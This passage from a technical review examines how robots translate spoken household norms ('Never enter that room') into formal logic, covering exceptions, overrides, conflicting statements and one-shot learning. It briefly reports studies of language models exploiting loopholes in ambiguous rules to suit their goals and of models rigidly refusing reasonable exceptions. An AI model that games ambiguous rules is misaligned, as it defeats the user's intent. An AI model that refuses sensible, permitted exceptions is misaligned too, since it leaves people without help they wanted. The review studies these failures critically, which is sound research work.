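Another example in the prompt seems to have its two actions reversed. For "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A", the formula forbids picking up A until the robot is at B. If A is a set of wheel covers and B is a room with a clean carpet, the robot has to drive in with bare wheels before it may pick up the covers. A language model that learns from the prompt could repeat the mistake when it translates similar sentences.

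Even a correct until formula may not last as long as the rule. Take "Never enter that room before knocking":

```
¬in(room12) W knock
```

The robot's first knock satisfies this formula permanently, so the robot may enter without knocking for the rest of its life. A standing rule has to start again each time the robot leaves the room:

```
(¬in(room12) W knock) ∧
G((in(room12) ∧ X ¬in(room12)) → X(¬in(room12) W knock))
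```

The part after G detects when the robot goes from inside to outside and requires a new knock from then on. The pie rule has the same weakness, since it covers one fish but not the fish that somebody buys next week. If a fish is already in the fridge when the speaker states the rule, the formula may not restrict the robot at all. *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms* reports a related flaw in some rules with deadlines, which a similar action can satisfy even if it happened before the rule took effect.

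### Which agents the rule binds

In a house with two robots and frequent visitors, "Never enter that room" could bind one robot, both robots or everybody. To express the difference, the predicate `in` needs a second argument for whoever is in the room:

```
this robot     G ¬in(self, room12)
every robot    G ∀r (robot(r) → ¬in(r, room12))
everybody      G ∀a ¬in(a, room12)
```

Many robot systems have no such argument. In Kasenberg and colleagues' logic, `leave` means that the robot itself leaves. Olson's extraction rules instead replace the person in the sentence with a variable that stands for anybody.

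The widest formula isn't a cautious default, because a planner tries to make its formulas true. Under the "everybody" version, the robot breaks the rule whenever a visitor walks into room 12, so it might block the doorway to keep people out, which is far from what the speaker asked for. Kasenberg and colleagues' robot shows this shift in meaning in its wording, since it puts "make sure that" before any rule of which it isn't the subject. A norm that binds visitors doesn't by itself give the robot a duty to enforce it. The robot could store the norm as a fact about the house and use it to warn a visitor, without planning to satisfy it.

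A translator can widen a rule in this way by accident. Yang and colleagues turn "don't turn on A" into G ¬is_switchedon(A), which tests A's state rather than the robot's action. The difference rarely matters while the robot is alone. But if A is a lamp and a person turns it on, the formula becomes false even though the robot has done nothing. A predicate for the action, such as `switchesOn(self, lamp)`, would avoid this.

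Rules for several robots can combine both kinds of scope. "A robot must watch every door" could mean that a single robot is responsible for all the doors, or that each door has a robot, possibly a different one:

```
one robot for all doors      ∃r ∀d G watches(r, d)
some robot for each door     ∀d ∃r G watches(r, d)
```

Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, tested sentences with this structure, such as "A child climbed every tree". They compared language models with people, who read short stories and rated how well such a sentence fitted. English speakers preferred surface scope, in which one child climbs all the trees. Under that reading, one robot would have to watch every door, but anyone who knew that the doors were on different floors would reconsider this interpretation.

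Fang and colleagues gave seven small or old models, with at most 7 billion parameters each, a story that fitted one reading of an ambiguous sentence, followed by the sentence itself, and measured how unexpected the sentence was. For "Every child climbed a tree", the models mostly favoured surface scope, as people do. For English sentences like "A child climbed every tree", four of the seven significantly favoured inverse scope, the opposite of the human preference, and the other three showed no clear preference. When Fang and colleagues asked the newer DeepSeek-R1 directly for a probability, it chose surface scope in over 73% of the English cases.

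The method has weaknesses. A story can make a sentence more predictable just by using similar words. And if all the children climb the same tree, "Every child climbed a tree" is true on both readings, so accepting the sentence doesn't show which reading a person or model used. Kamath, Schuster and colleagues (2024) found in *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models* that some models could identify the reading people prefer with over 90% accuracy. They tested models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so that result is also several generations old.

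A model that can identify the usual reading of a rule may still not act on it. In Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin's *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), some models with a goal that conflicted with an ambiguous rule chose whichever grouping of "and" and "or" suited the goal. This is a reason to settle a norm's scope when the robot receives it, before the model has a task that could favor one reading.

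### Who has tested the defaults

The developers of these robot systems chose the defaults themselves. They did involve other people in their studies, but mostly for different purposes.

Yang and colleagues had LTL experts write the constraints and check the formulas. To test how much ambiguity contributed to the failures of a language model given its rules in English, they also had the experts reword those rules to match the verified formulas. The clearer wording made little difference. The model's safety rate, the share of runs in which it never broke a constraint, went from 56% to 54% in one set of tasks and from 56% to 62% in the other, so ambiguity was probably not its main problem. But the experts already knew what the formulas meant, so the result is weak evidence of how an untrained speaker would understand "before" or "don't".

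Wang and colleagues relaxed "Always hold the gem" to give the robot time to fetch the gem first, and they call this reading "surely the intent of any human speaker". They are very likely right, but they didn't ask any speakers. Their six annotators described what the robots did and never had to interpret a command.

Kasenberg and colleagues recruited 90 people online and used the ratings of 89. Participants read conversations with the shopping robot and rated whether they understood it, understood how it made decisions and trusted it to obey norms. Some of them read that the robot "must leave the store while holding everything", but none of the rating questions covered what would count as breaking that rule. The method behind Fang and colleagues' human data would suit this question well. Researchers could tell people a story in which the robot comes home with only the glasses, then ask whether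 it did what the user had told it to do.

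## Exceptions and changes to earlier rules

Most household rules have exceptions. The speaker may state one together with the rule ("Never enter that room unless I call you"), and the software then has to include it in the formula. The speaker may also add one later ("You may enter on Fridays"), and the software has to reconcile it with the rule already in memory. Other exceptions go unstated, because few people think to tell a robot what to do if the forbidden room catches fire. In those cases, the software has to decide whether the robot should break a clearly worded rule.

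### One call and two entries

The most direct translation of "Never enter that room unless I call you" treats "unless" as weak until:

```
¬in(room12) W call
```

As with the rule about knocking, one call satisfies this formula permanently. The same repair, restarting the prohibition whenever the robot leaves, makes each entry depend on a fresh call:

```
(¬in(room12) W call) ∧
G((in(room12) ∧ X ¬in(room12)) → X(¬in(room12) W call))
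```

The formulas disagree about a day with one call and two entries:

| Time | What happens | One call ends the ban | Each entry needs a fresh call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | the robot is in the corridor | kept | kept |
| 9:10 | the speaker calls it from room 12 | kept, and now satisfied for good | kept |
| 9:11 | the robot goes in | kept | kept |
| 9:15 | the robot leaves | kept | kept, but the ban starts again |
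| 9:20 | the robot goes in again, without a new call | kept | broken |

Whether the second entry was wrong depends on why the robot went back. If the speaker called it in to ask for a glass of water, the robot is bringing the water at 9:20, and the fresh-call formula would make it stop at the door. If it is going back to vacuum, the speaker can fairly complain, but the shorter formula allows it. Both formulas count calls, while the speaker was probably thinking of errands. A closer translation would use a state, `summoned`, which starts with the call and ends when the robot has done what the speaker wanted:

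```
G((¬in(room12) ∧ X in(room12)) → X summoned)
```

The robot may cross the threshold only while a summons is in force. The drawback is that another component must determine when the errand is over.

Under the fresh-call formula, calls never expire, so a robot that was charging when the speaker called at 9:10 may still go in at midnight. A call also counts only if the speaker makes it while the robot is outside. If the speaker says "Come back when you've emptied the bin" while the robot is still in the room, the robot has no permission to return.

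An exception that names a period is easier to translate. "Never enter that room except on Fridays" becomes G(¬friday → ¬in(room12)), because `friday` stays true all day. The same pattern fails for a call, which lasts a second or two: G(¬call → ¬in(room12)) would let the robot be inside only while the speaker was actually calling. "Except" can also take individual things out of a group, as in "Never enter the bedrooms except the nursery." The exception then restricts the variable:

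```
G ∀r ((bedroom(r) ∧ r ≠ nursery) → ¬in(r))
```

### Chains of "unless"

None of these formulas requires the robot to come when the speaker calls. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, argue that "unless" doesn't require it either. Their example is "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome." Most listeners conclude that she won't attend if she is in Rome. But the speaker can add, without contradiction, that she may still join remotely from there, so the sentence only suggests this conclusion. Following the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, they define "A unless B" as "if not B, then A" and nothing more. On that definition, a robot that ignores the call still follows the rule. A speaker who wants it to come has to add something like "in which case come at once".

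SLEEC rules, which cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, are built around the phrase "unless … in which case …". Lawyers, ethicists and other specialists write them for machines such as care robots. In Troquard and colleagues' nursing home example, a robot should open the curtains when a user asks, unless the user is undressed. In that case it should keep them closed and explain why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them.

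The general pattern has conditions C, most of which the robot can sense, and obligations O:

```
IF C0 THEN O0,
UNLESS C1 IN WHICH CASE O1,
UNLESS C2 IN WHICH CASE O2
```

To compile such a rule into logic, Troquard and colleagues read each "unless" as an exception to whatever came just before it. They then collect the conditions that lead to each obligation:

```
C0 ∧ ¬C1        → O0
C0 ∧ C1 ∧ ¬C2   → O1
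C0 ∧ C1 ∧ C2    → O2
```

For the curtains, this gives:

```
asks ∧ dressed                   → open
asks ∧ ¬dressed ∧ ¬distressed    → keepClosed ∧ explain
asks ∧ ¬dressed ∧ distressed     → open
```

If an undressed and highly distressed user asks, only the last line applies, and the robot opens the curtains. Ordinary reasoning software can process such formulas. Working out what a set of rules requires is computationally hard in the worst case (coNP-complete), but a household is unlikely to have enough rules for this to matter.

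Troquard and colleagues also run the example as a logic program, where a missing fact counts as false. The user therefore counts as undressed until the robot records that they are dressed, which protects their privacy if the camera fails. The same convention works less well for a distressed user, because distress that the robot hasn't detected has no effect on the rule.

The nesting can cause trouble when exceptions are independent of each other. Take "Stay out of room 12, unless I call you, in which case come in, unless there's a fire, in which case get help." Compiled in the same way, it becomes:

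```
¬call          → stayOut
call ∧ ¬fire   → comeIn
call ∧ fire    → getHelp
```

If a fire breaks out and nobody has called the robot, only the top line applies, so the robot stays out and doesn't fetch help. Troquard and colleagues mention another way of bracketing the pattern, under which the fire would count even if nobody had called the robot. Their curtains example doesn't distinguish the two bracketings, because a distressed user who is dressed gets open curtains under either.

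Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, also object to "unless" as a logical connective, since a chain of them can produce formulas that aren't equivalent. They replace it with explicit IF, ELSE IF and ELSE branches. The author of the room rule would then have to decide which condition comes first:

```
IF fire THEN getHelp
ELSE IF call THEN comeIn
ELSE stayOut
```

Exceptions also need a cut-off when their conditions are matters of degree. Assadi and Inverardi give each type of clothing a score (such as 0.4 for a top, 0.5 for trousers or a skirt and 1 for a dress) and count the user as dressed if the total reaches a threshold the user chose, such as 0.8. A shirt and trousers reach that threshold, but a sock and a hat don't. They estimate distress from heart rate, blood pressure and temperature, adjusted for age. These readings are a rough guide to distress at best,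 since exercise also raises heart rate.

### Looking for exceptions before the robot needs them

SLEEC rules can contradict each other, and a contradiction often means that somebody forgot an exception. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a home-care robot with two emergency rules. If the smoke alarm goes off, it must call for help within two minutes. If it finds the user on the floor, it must call within four minutes, but if the user refuses, it must not call during those four minutes.

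Suppose the user falls, refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The smoke rule requires a call by the third minute, but the refusal blocks calls until the fourth. A model checker finds such conflicts between pairs of rules automatically by searching possible sequences of events for violations. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the block to one minute, which works because the alarm always leaves two minutes to call. But then a refusal blocks calls for only a minute even when there is no smoke. Adding "unless the smoke alarm sounds" to the refusal rule would resolve the conflict without shortening the block in those cases.

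A separate tool checks whether the whole set of rules is over-restrictive, meaning that it excludes something the robot needs to be able to do. In the running example, such a check could show that the ban on room 12 prevents the robot from reaching someone who has collapsed there, but only if the developers had listed reaching a collapsed person among the things that must stay possible.

Most lawyers and ethicists can't read a model checker's output, which is a bare sequence of events and clock ticks. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) offers them an interface and help in diagnosing faulty rules. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) gives a language model the model checker's output, the rules and a description of the robot. The language model then describes a situation in which the rules clash, explains the type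 of error and suggests two repairs.

They tried the tool with two small groups of specialists in law, ethics and psychology. Each group had 25 minutes to repair a set of rules with the language model, and then 25 minutes to repair a different set without it:

| Rules for | Help from the model | Resolved | Time | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| care robot | yes | 4 of 4 | 12.5 minutes | 4 |
| care robot | no | 2 of 4 | ran out | 6 |
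| forest drone | yes | 4 of 4 | 25 minutes | 6 |
| forest drone | no | 2 of 4 | ran out | 8 |

Practice can't explain the result, because both groups used the model first. Tiredness might explain some of it, and two groups are too few to say much about the size of the effect. Participants also reported some syntax problems in the suggested repairs. Using the language model here is fairly safe because the model checker retests every repair, but this only shows that the rules are consistent. The specialists still have to judge whether a repair preserves what they meant.

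### Deleting a rule or overriding it

When someone tells Kasenberg and colleagues' shopping robot "You may leave the store," the robot deletes the rule "You must not leave the store." The permission has to match the prohibition exactly, and the robot doesn't save the permission itself.

This works for a permission that cancels the whole rule. Now suppose the robot has stored "Never enter that room" and the speaker says "You may enter on Fridays." No stored rule forbids entering on Fridays in particular, so a robot that needs an exact match has nothing to delete. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest approximate matching as a future improvement, but here it would delete the entire ban. The alternative is to keep the ban and store the permission as an override for Fridays:

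| What the software does with the permission | Entering on Friday | Entering on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| looks for an identical prohibition to delete | forbidden | forbidden |
| deletes the most similar prohibition | allowed | allowed |
| stores the permission as an override | allowed | forbidden |

Only the override gives the result the speaker wants. With deletion, the speaker would have to lift the ban and then impose a narrower one, in words hardly anybody would use: "You may enter that room. You must not enter that room while it is not Friday."

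The methods also differ if the speaker later says, "Don't enter on Fridays any more." If the software stored an override, it can withdraw that override, and the original ban covers Fridays again. If it deleted the original ban, the new instruction creates a ban only on Fridays, and the robot may enter on the other six days. An override also records a strong permission in von Wright's sense, which deletion can't do.

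When the permission comes first and "Never enter that room" follows, deletion and override can lead to the same result. When Kasenberg and colleagues' robot receives the permission, it has nothing to delete and keeps no record of the permission, so the later ban applies every day. A system that stores both statements needs a rule for deciding between them.

Kasenberg and colleagues also give each new norm priority over all earlier ones. This works well when a user is correcting the robot, but it is risky for moral rules. Suppose the robot has spent its money on the glasses and the user adds, "You must leave the store while holding the watch." The new rule would outrank the older one against stealing, so the robot's best plan would be to steal the watch.

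The paper proposes showing the user what the robot would do if the new norm had different priorities, and perhaps making some moral norms impossible to remove. The system already offers a partial safeguard, because a user can begin with "Suppose", ask what the robot would do under the changed rules, and confirm with "Make it so" only if the answer is acceptable.

### Which statement wins

Programs that manage norms for several agents usually settle conflicts with three legal maxims: prefer the more specific norm, the more recent one, or the one from the higher authority. The maxims can give opposite results. If "You may enter on Fridays" is followed by "Never enter that room", the permission is more specific but the ban is more recent.

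Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, derive the outcome from a small set of inference rules. Their system keeps every statement together with the time when the speaker made it. It never edits or deletes one. Instead, it works out what the speaker now wants from the whole list:

1. A prohibition passes down to more specific actions. "Do not help me cook" also rules out helping to cook vegetables.
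2. An obligation passes up to more general actions. Anyone who must wear a helmet must wear head protection.
3. A permission makes the more general actions not forbidden and the more specific ones not obligatory.
4. All these inferences are defeasible, which means that certain later statements can block them.

Applied to the running example, the calculus gives these results:

| Earlier statement | Later statement | Result for room 12 |
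|---|---|---|
| "Never enter that room" | "You may enter that room on Fridays" | forbidden except on Fridays |
| "You may enter that room on Fridays" | "Never enter that room" | forbidden every day |
| "Never enter that room" | "You may enter the bedrooms" (room 12 is one) | still forbidden |

In the top row, the permission blocks the ban only on Fridays, when both apply. The second row is more debatable. A speaker who says "Never enter that room" months after allowing Friday visits may have changed their mind, or may be repeating the general rule and taking the Friday exception for granted. The calculus always treats the later instruction as a change of mind. For a prohibition, this is the more cautious reading, since the speaker can easily restate the exception.

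Olson and colleagues argue that the bottom row, where the more specific norm seems to override the general one, contains no conflict, because a general permission doesn't extend to every particular case. Permission to cook, for example, doesn't include permission to cook vegetables if the speaker has ruled vegetables out. They conclude that the more recent statement takes precedence in every real conflict, and that specificity seems to decide the outcome only where the statements are compatible.

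This reading of permission can be too narrow. When a speaker says "You can go anywhere in the house now", they probably want to lift the ban on room 12. If the software stores that sentence as a permission for the general action of entering a room, the ban stays in force. A translator could avoid this by turning "anywhere" into a separate permission for each room, which would override any older ban on that room.

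A one-off order can cause the opposite error. In one of Olson and colleagues' examples, a speaker says "Do not help me cook" and weeks later "Help me cook these vegetables." The calculus treats the second sentence as an obligation that limits the ban from then on. "Fetch the mop from room 12" would likewise leave the robot with a lasting exception for fetching the mop, when the order should suspend the ban for only one trip. The software therefore has to distinguish commands from norms before it compares their dates.

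Olson corrects some of the conditions that block inferences in the calculus in his dissertation. He also points out that without further limits the calculation may never finish, because a rich enough language contains infinitely many descriptions of actions and contexts to check. The calculus covers only one speaker's statements, so it can't determine what the robot should do when one person forbids the room and another allows it.

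### The fire nobody mentioned

The strongest reason for using a language model's common sense is that no speaker can list every exception. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, compare rules with contracts, which economists call incomplete because they can't specify what to do in every possible situation. People cope with the gaps by using judgement. The study gave 303 people ten scenarios, each with a rule and a request to break it. Many participants agreed to break the rule when following it seemed pointless or harmful:

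- 92.3% bought flour for a friend's birthday cake at one cent over the friend's price limit;
- 83.3% drove through a red light to help someone who had fainted on the pavement ahead;
- 72.7% accepted the return of a shirt that had arrived torn, although the policy required its original condition.

The 13 language models in the study, including OpenAI's o1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were much stricter than people. Each scenario had six versions with different degrees of violation, making 60 cases. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 cases, and less often than Gemini models in 48. The models were most flexible in two scenarios, including the red-light one, which is mildly encouraging for robots that have to respond to a fire. Telling the models to reason in terms of ethics made little difference. GPT-4o, for example, still refused to buy the flour when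 asked to consider consequences, because the friend might be upset about the extra cent.

Training helped more. Before training, GPT-4o's refusal rates differed from people's by an average of 42.6 percentage points. Training on yes-or-no answers from 303 people reduced the gap to 29.3 points, but training on written explanations from only 50 people reduced it to 15.9. On scenarios outside the training data, the gap was 23.6 points. A model can therefore learn something about when people make exceptions without being given a list of them. These models are at least a year old, so current ones may be less rigid before training.

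But an exception that strangers would make isn't necessarily one the speaker would consent to. The participants said what they would do, and nobody asked the friend who had set the price limit. If room 12 holds dangerous chemicals, most people might still send the robot in after a crying child, but the speaker may know that the robot's motor could ignite the fumes. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues accept that following a rule rigidly may be preferable where an exception could have serious legal consequences or affect many other people.

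Although models may be too strict about exceptions nobody wrote down, newer ones also grant written exceptions when they shouldn't. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests whether models can apply a written policy, sometimes with exceptions, to a conversation. A common failure is to grant an exception because one phrase resembles its condition, even though the rest of the context shows that it doesn't apply. A robot with the rule "Never enter that room except in an emergency" might hear "It's an emergency, we're out of milk!" and go in. An unfinished errand in the room could make this mistake more likely, as Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin's study of loopholes suggests.

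The position of an exception can also change how a model applies a rule. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek judged an agent's behaviour safe in three out of three runs, matching the reference answer. When the researchers rewrote the policy with its exception at the beginning, the verdict changed to unsafe. They picked this case to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen. But a household rule should mean the same thing whether the speaker says "Unless there's a fire, stay out" or "Stay out unless there's a fire," and correct translations of the two sentences into formulas would be equivalent.

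For a prohibition like the running example, a language model's judgement is probably most useful for deciding when to ask. If the robot hears water running in room 12, the model can recognise that the speaker might want an exception and have the robot call them, though this causes a short delay. Even the fire may not require an exception, because a robot with a smoke rule like the care robot's can call the emergency services from the corridor, which G ¬in(room12) allows. It is more difficult if someone has collapsed inside and the speaker can't be reached. A written exception agreed in advance is then safer than letting the model decide on the spot, provided the robot can detect the person from outside the door.

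## Learning a norm from a single instruction

Someone who tells a robot "Never enter that room" expects to say it once. One-shot norm learning means storing a usable norm after a single instruction like this. *Teaching Perception* (2019), a paper on a robot architecture named ALIA, describes one-shot learning as "essentially just remembering (with appropriate generalization)", whereas a statistical learner may need hundreds of examples. Remembering a sentence is easy for a computer, but the robot can only make use of it under certain conditions:

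- it must know the words in the sentence, or have a way to learn the missing ones;
- it must store the rule in a form that its planner consults from the next action on;
- it needs some grounds for trusting the speaker.

Pepper, the robot that asks its partner what it may do in each new place, fails the second condition because it saves the answers but doesn't consult them. Giving the planner the rule directly doesn't guarantee compliance either. In *NormAct* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether robots follow unspoken social norms, more specific cues raised compliance from 38% to 97% for giving way, but only from 7% to 49% for giving priority to an elder.

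### A rule that runs before the action

In *Verbal Programming of Robot Behavior*, Connell (2019) used ALIA to teach a small forklift robot by talking to it. ALIA stores inference rules, which derive new facts, and operators, which specify what the robot should do when something happens. A user can add either kind by speaking. One sentence in the demonstration is a prohibition: "You should never grab a person but instead say I'm not allowed to."

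ALIA processes every command in three stages, before, during and after the action, and it attaches this prohibition to the first stage. In simplified notation, the new operator is:

```
before:   grab x, where x is a person
do:       say "I'm not allowed to"
then:     cancel the command
```

The robot's sensors can't reliably tell whether something is a person, so the user adds two pieces of information: "If something is a girl it is a person" and "Mary is a girl." The user then says "Grab Mary":

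1. ALIA records who is speaking and posts the command to grab Mary.
2. Before starting the action, it looks for all operators attached to the "before" stage of grabbing.
3. The new operator applies only if Mary is a person. Nobody has said so, but ALIA derives it from the two sentences about girls and Mary.
4. The operator runs, and the robot says that it isn't allowed to.
5. The last line of the operator makes the command fail, so the gripper never closes on Mary.

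For ordinary commands, ALIA chooses among the matching operators partly at random. The user's wording affects the odds, since "you could" gives an operator a weight of 0.8 and "you must always" gives it 1.2. Prohibitions aren't subject to this random choice, because ALIA runs every matching operator in the "before" stage. It also posts each step of a taught procedure as a separate command. If somebody taught the robot "To hug, grab then raise", the ban should therefore stop it from hugging Mary as well.

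The protection depends on ALIA inferring that Mary is a person, and it could fail in two ways. First, to prevent endless chains of reasoning, an inference rule can't use the conclusion of another inference rule. If the user says that toddlers are children, that children are people and that Mary is a toddler, ALIA won't conclude that Mary is a person unless it has already combined the two rules. Second, ALIA discards facts soon after using them. The ban on grabbing people stays in memory, but the fact that Mary is a girl may not, and without it the robot would grab her.

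ALIA's method suits "Never grab a person" better than "Never enter that room". It compares a ban with the action named in the command, so a ban on entering would stop "Enter that room" but not "Drive forward" when the robot is facing the open door. The formula G ¬in(room12) ("always stay out of room 12") covers both commands because it tests where the robot is. ALIA can also react to events. When a user tells it "If something is very close then drive backwards", the software keeps checking for objects within five centimetres. A similar operator could make the robot back away from room 12 if a sensor detected when the robot reached the doorway.

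The evidence for this is a video of one robot, not a measured trial. It shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often the robot would understand a rule from a first-time user. Connell restricted the speech recogniser to a grammar of plausible sentences to stop it hearing "pick up the block" as "peacock the block". The grammar is less useful for telling "You can go in there" from "You can't go in there", since both are plausible. A system that learns from hundreds of examples can tolerate a few such errors, but a one-shot learner will store the wrong rule if it mishears the instruction.

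### Learning a word and using it at once

Two years earlier, Scheutz, Krause and colleagues (2017), in *Spoken Instruction-Based One-Shot Object and Action Learning in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, had dealt with unknown words. They extended DIARC, the architecture that Kasenberg and colleagues later used for their shopping robot. In one demonstration, a person says "Pick up the knife by the handle" to a robot that has never heard the word "handle":

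1. The speech recogniser finds no match for the sound. It saves the recording under the label UT1, for "unknown token 1".
2. The parser infers from the rest of the sentence that UT1 is a noun and names a part of the knife.
3. The vision system doesn't know what a UT1 looks like, so the attempt to pick up the knife fails. The robot asks what a handle is, playing back the person's own recording of the word.
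4. The person answers, "The orange part of the knife is the handle."
5. The vision system links UT1 to the orange part. When the person repeats the command, the robot picks up the knife there.

In a second demonstration, another robot learned to do a squat from four spoken steps: raise your hands, crouch, stand up, lower your hands.

The robots learned what a handle is and how to squat, but not norms for when they should or shouldn't use this knowledge. A norm learner still needs the same ability, because it can't follow "Never enter the scullery" if it hasn't learned the word "scullery". A language model could supply the word's meaning. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) proposes a robot that uses a language model to help it understand speech. But a language model wouldn't have the information to identify which room in a particular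 house is the scullery.

The robot with the knife asked its question because an action had failed. A prohibition doesn't start an action, so the robot could store a ban on entering the scullery and detect no problem until it had already driven in. The software would have to check for unknown words when it stores the rule.

In Scheutz and colleagues' design, a robot can pass what it learns directly to others with the same architecture. Someone with several robots would only have to state each rule once, but if one robot misheard a rule, the error would spread to the rest. Scheutz and colleagues describe new knowledge as purely additive, meaning that it leaves existing knowledge unchanged. That works for learning what "handle" means, but a new norm can contradict an old one.

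The evidence is again two videos. Scheutz and colleagues put the success rate at nearly 100% when somebody repeats a command after the lesson, but they don't give the number of trials. They argue that testing a sample of definitions would make little sense because the grammar allows infinitely many, and a correct algorithm, like multiplication, doesn't become more correct each time it succeeds. This is a fair point about the algorithm, but only a trial with ordinary users could test whether people would phrase their instructions in ways that the grammar covers.

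### Handing over a knife

A robot that can grasp a knife anywhere still has to learn which part it should grasp. Sarathy, Oosterveld and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Cognitive Affordances for Objects from Natural Language Instruction*, built on the 2017 system to teach robots this. Their robot hears three sentences. It learns from the first that knives are for cutting, and from the second that it should hold a knife by the handle when picking it up. The third is "To pass a knife grab the knife by the blade."

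This last sentence is close to a norm. It tells the robot to leave the handle free for the other person, although the handle might be easier to grasp. The software stores it as a rule with a condition on the left and the required grasp on the right:

```
knife(K) ∧ context(pass)  ⇒[0.95, 1]  grasp K by the blade
```

The interval expresses uncertainty. Its lower end, 0.95, is the support the instruction gives to the rule, and its upper end, 1, means that nothing counts against the rule. An interval of [0, 1] would mean complete ignorance.

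The software checks whether the speaker is a trusted source before storing the rule, which the robot can then use immediately. When somebody says "Pass me something used for cutting", the software looks up its rules at each step of the action. Following the rule about cutting, the vision system looks for a knife. At the grasping step, two rules concern knives, but only one applies to passing, so the software discards every grasp except those on the blade.

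A speaker can weaken a rule by adding a qualifier. In the tests, "generally" meant 0.95, "often" 0.75, "sometimes" 0.5 and "occasionally" 0.25. Sarathy and colleagues suggest that the same number could also reflect how much the robot trusts the speaker, or how well it heard the sentence. Combining these in one number would be a problem for norms, because a clearly spoken "Sometimes stay out of that room" and a firm "Never enter that room" that the robot only partly heard could both get 0.5. The robot should expect exceptions to the first rule, but ask the speaker to repeat the second.

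In a simulation, Sarathy and colleagues taught the robot 32 rules about eight objects and gave it 15 commands in each of ten scenes. They repeated the test with the rules about what each object is good for in reverse order, so that a shoe became the best container and a mug the worst. The robot chose correctly every time, which they had expected because the simulation had no noise. The result therefore confirms that the software works as designed, but it is little evidence of how well the robot would perform in a kitchen. They also provide a video of a real robot.

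The reversed rules were a good test because a robot relying on built-in common sense would have picked the mug. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, tests language models in the same way. It reverses a rule to serve elders before children, since a model might follow the familiar version by default, regardless of the instruction.

### Whether one person's word is enough

A trusted speaker can still be the wrong person to set a particular rule. Connell's robot handles authority with another spoken rule: "If Rick tells you to do something don't but instead complain." ALIA records who gives each command, so this operator can cancel Rick's orders the same way the earlier one protects Mary. But the operator runs only before an action, so it probably wouldn't stop Rick from teaching the robot a new rule.

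One instruction is enough to establish a norm when the speaker is making the rule, as when the owner of a house says "Never enter that room". But a passenger who says "You should not eat on the bus" is reporting a rule that other people made and may be mistaken, so it helps to hear the rule from more people.

Olson and Forbus's system attaches each speaker's statement to a norm frame as evidence and combines the statements using Dempster–Shafer theory. The possible answers are Obligatory, Optional and Impermissible, and the theory distributes a total weight of 1 over sets of these answers. Any weight that the evidence doesn't justify giving to a smaller set stays on the set of all three, which represents "don't know".

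If two people say that room 12 is off limits and the robot assigns 0.6 to Impermissible for each statement, each leaves 0.4 uncommitted. The combined evidence is uncommitted only where both statements are, so 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 remains uncommitted and the other 0.84 goes to Impermissible.

A third person now says "You can go in", and the robot puts 0.6 on Optional. The system multiplies the weights for each combination:

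| | Third speaker: Optional (0.6) | Third speaker: uncommitted (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| First two: Impermissible (0.84) | contradiction, 0.504 | Impermissible, 0.336 |
| First two: uncommitted (0.16) | Optional, 0.096 | uncommitted, 0.064 |

Dempster's rule of combination discards the contradictory part and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The remaining weights total 0.496, so belief in Impermissible is 0.336 / 0.496, or about 0.68. Optional gets 0.19, and 0.13 stays uncommitted.

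To decide whether it believes a norm, the system averages two numbers. Belief is the weight that directly supports the answer, and plausibility is all the weight that doesn't contradict it. The average has to reach 0.9:

| Statements so far | Belief in Impermissible | Plausibility | Average | Believed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one against entering | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 | no |
| two against entering | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.92 | yes |
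| two against, one for | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.74 | no |

With these weights, the robot adopts the ban after the second speaker and drops it after the third, although most of the evidence still supports the ban. If the robot also treats anything it doesn't believe is forbidden as allowed, it will then consider itself allowed to enter the room.

The 2021 system gives every statement a weight of 0.9, whoever makes it. A single statement then gives an average of 0.95, which is enough for the system to adopt a norm. However, a single statement can also undo a ban. If the owner forbids the robot to enter a room and a visitor says "You can go in", the system assigns each instruction a belief of 0.47 and adopts neither.

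Olson and Forbus illustrate the pooling with advice about eating on a bus. The driver and a sign say it's allowed, two friends say it isn't, and a stranger says the robot should eat there. Optional and Impermissible both end up at 0.47. The pooling gives the driver no more weight than the stranger, even though the driver presumably knows the rules of the bus.

In 2024, the two researchers replaced the fixed weight with an estimate of each speaker's reliability, as part of a formal theory of how to learn from normative testimony. The theory requires that:

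- agreement between speakers strengthens a conclusion;
- neither the order nor the grouping of the statements matters;
- going over the same statement twice adds nothing;
- no speaker can completely cancel out another;
- the learner never believes two incompatible norms at once.

Dempster's rule alone fails two of these requirements. If the robot gave one speaker a weight of 1, the rule would discard the statements of everyone who disagreed, so the theory always leaves some doubt, 0.1 by default. The software also tracks which statements it has already combined so that it doesn't count any twice.

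In the paper's example, a visitor to an island is in the library when a friend whispers that people on the island don't have to wear shoes in public. Later, a barista whose boss has just scolded him shouts at a customer to put on shoes. The visitor gives the friend a reliability of 0.9 and the barista only 0.3, because the barista was under pressure. The belief that shoes aren't obligatory comes to 0.86, with an average of 0.91, which is just enough for the visitor to accept it.

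In this theory, the listener estimates a speaker's reliability by introspection, asking how often they would say what they really believed if they were in the speaker's position. A robot has no such experience to draw on, and the researchers acknowledge this as an open problem.

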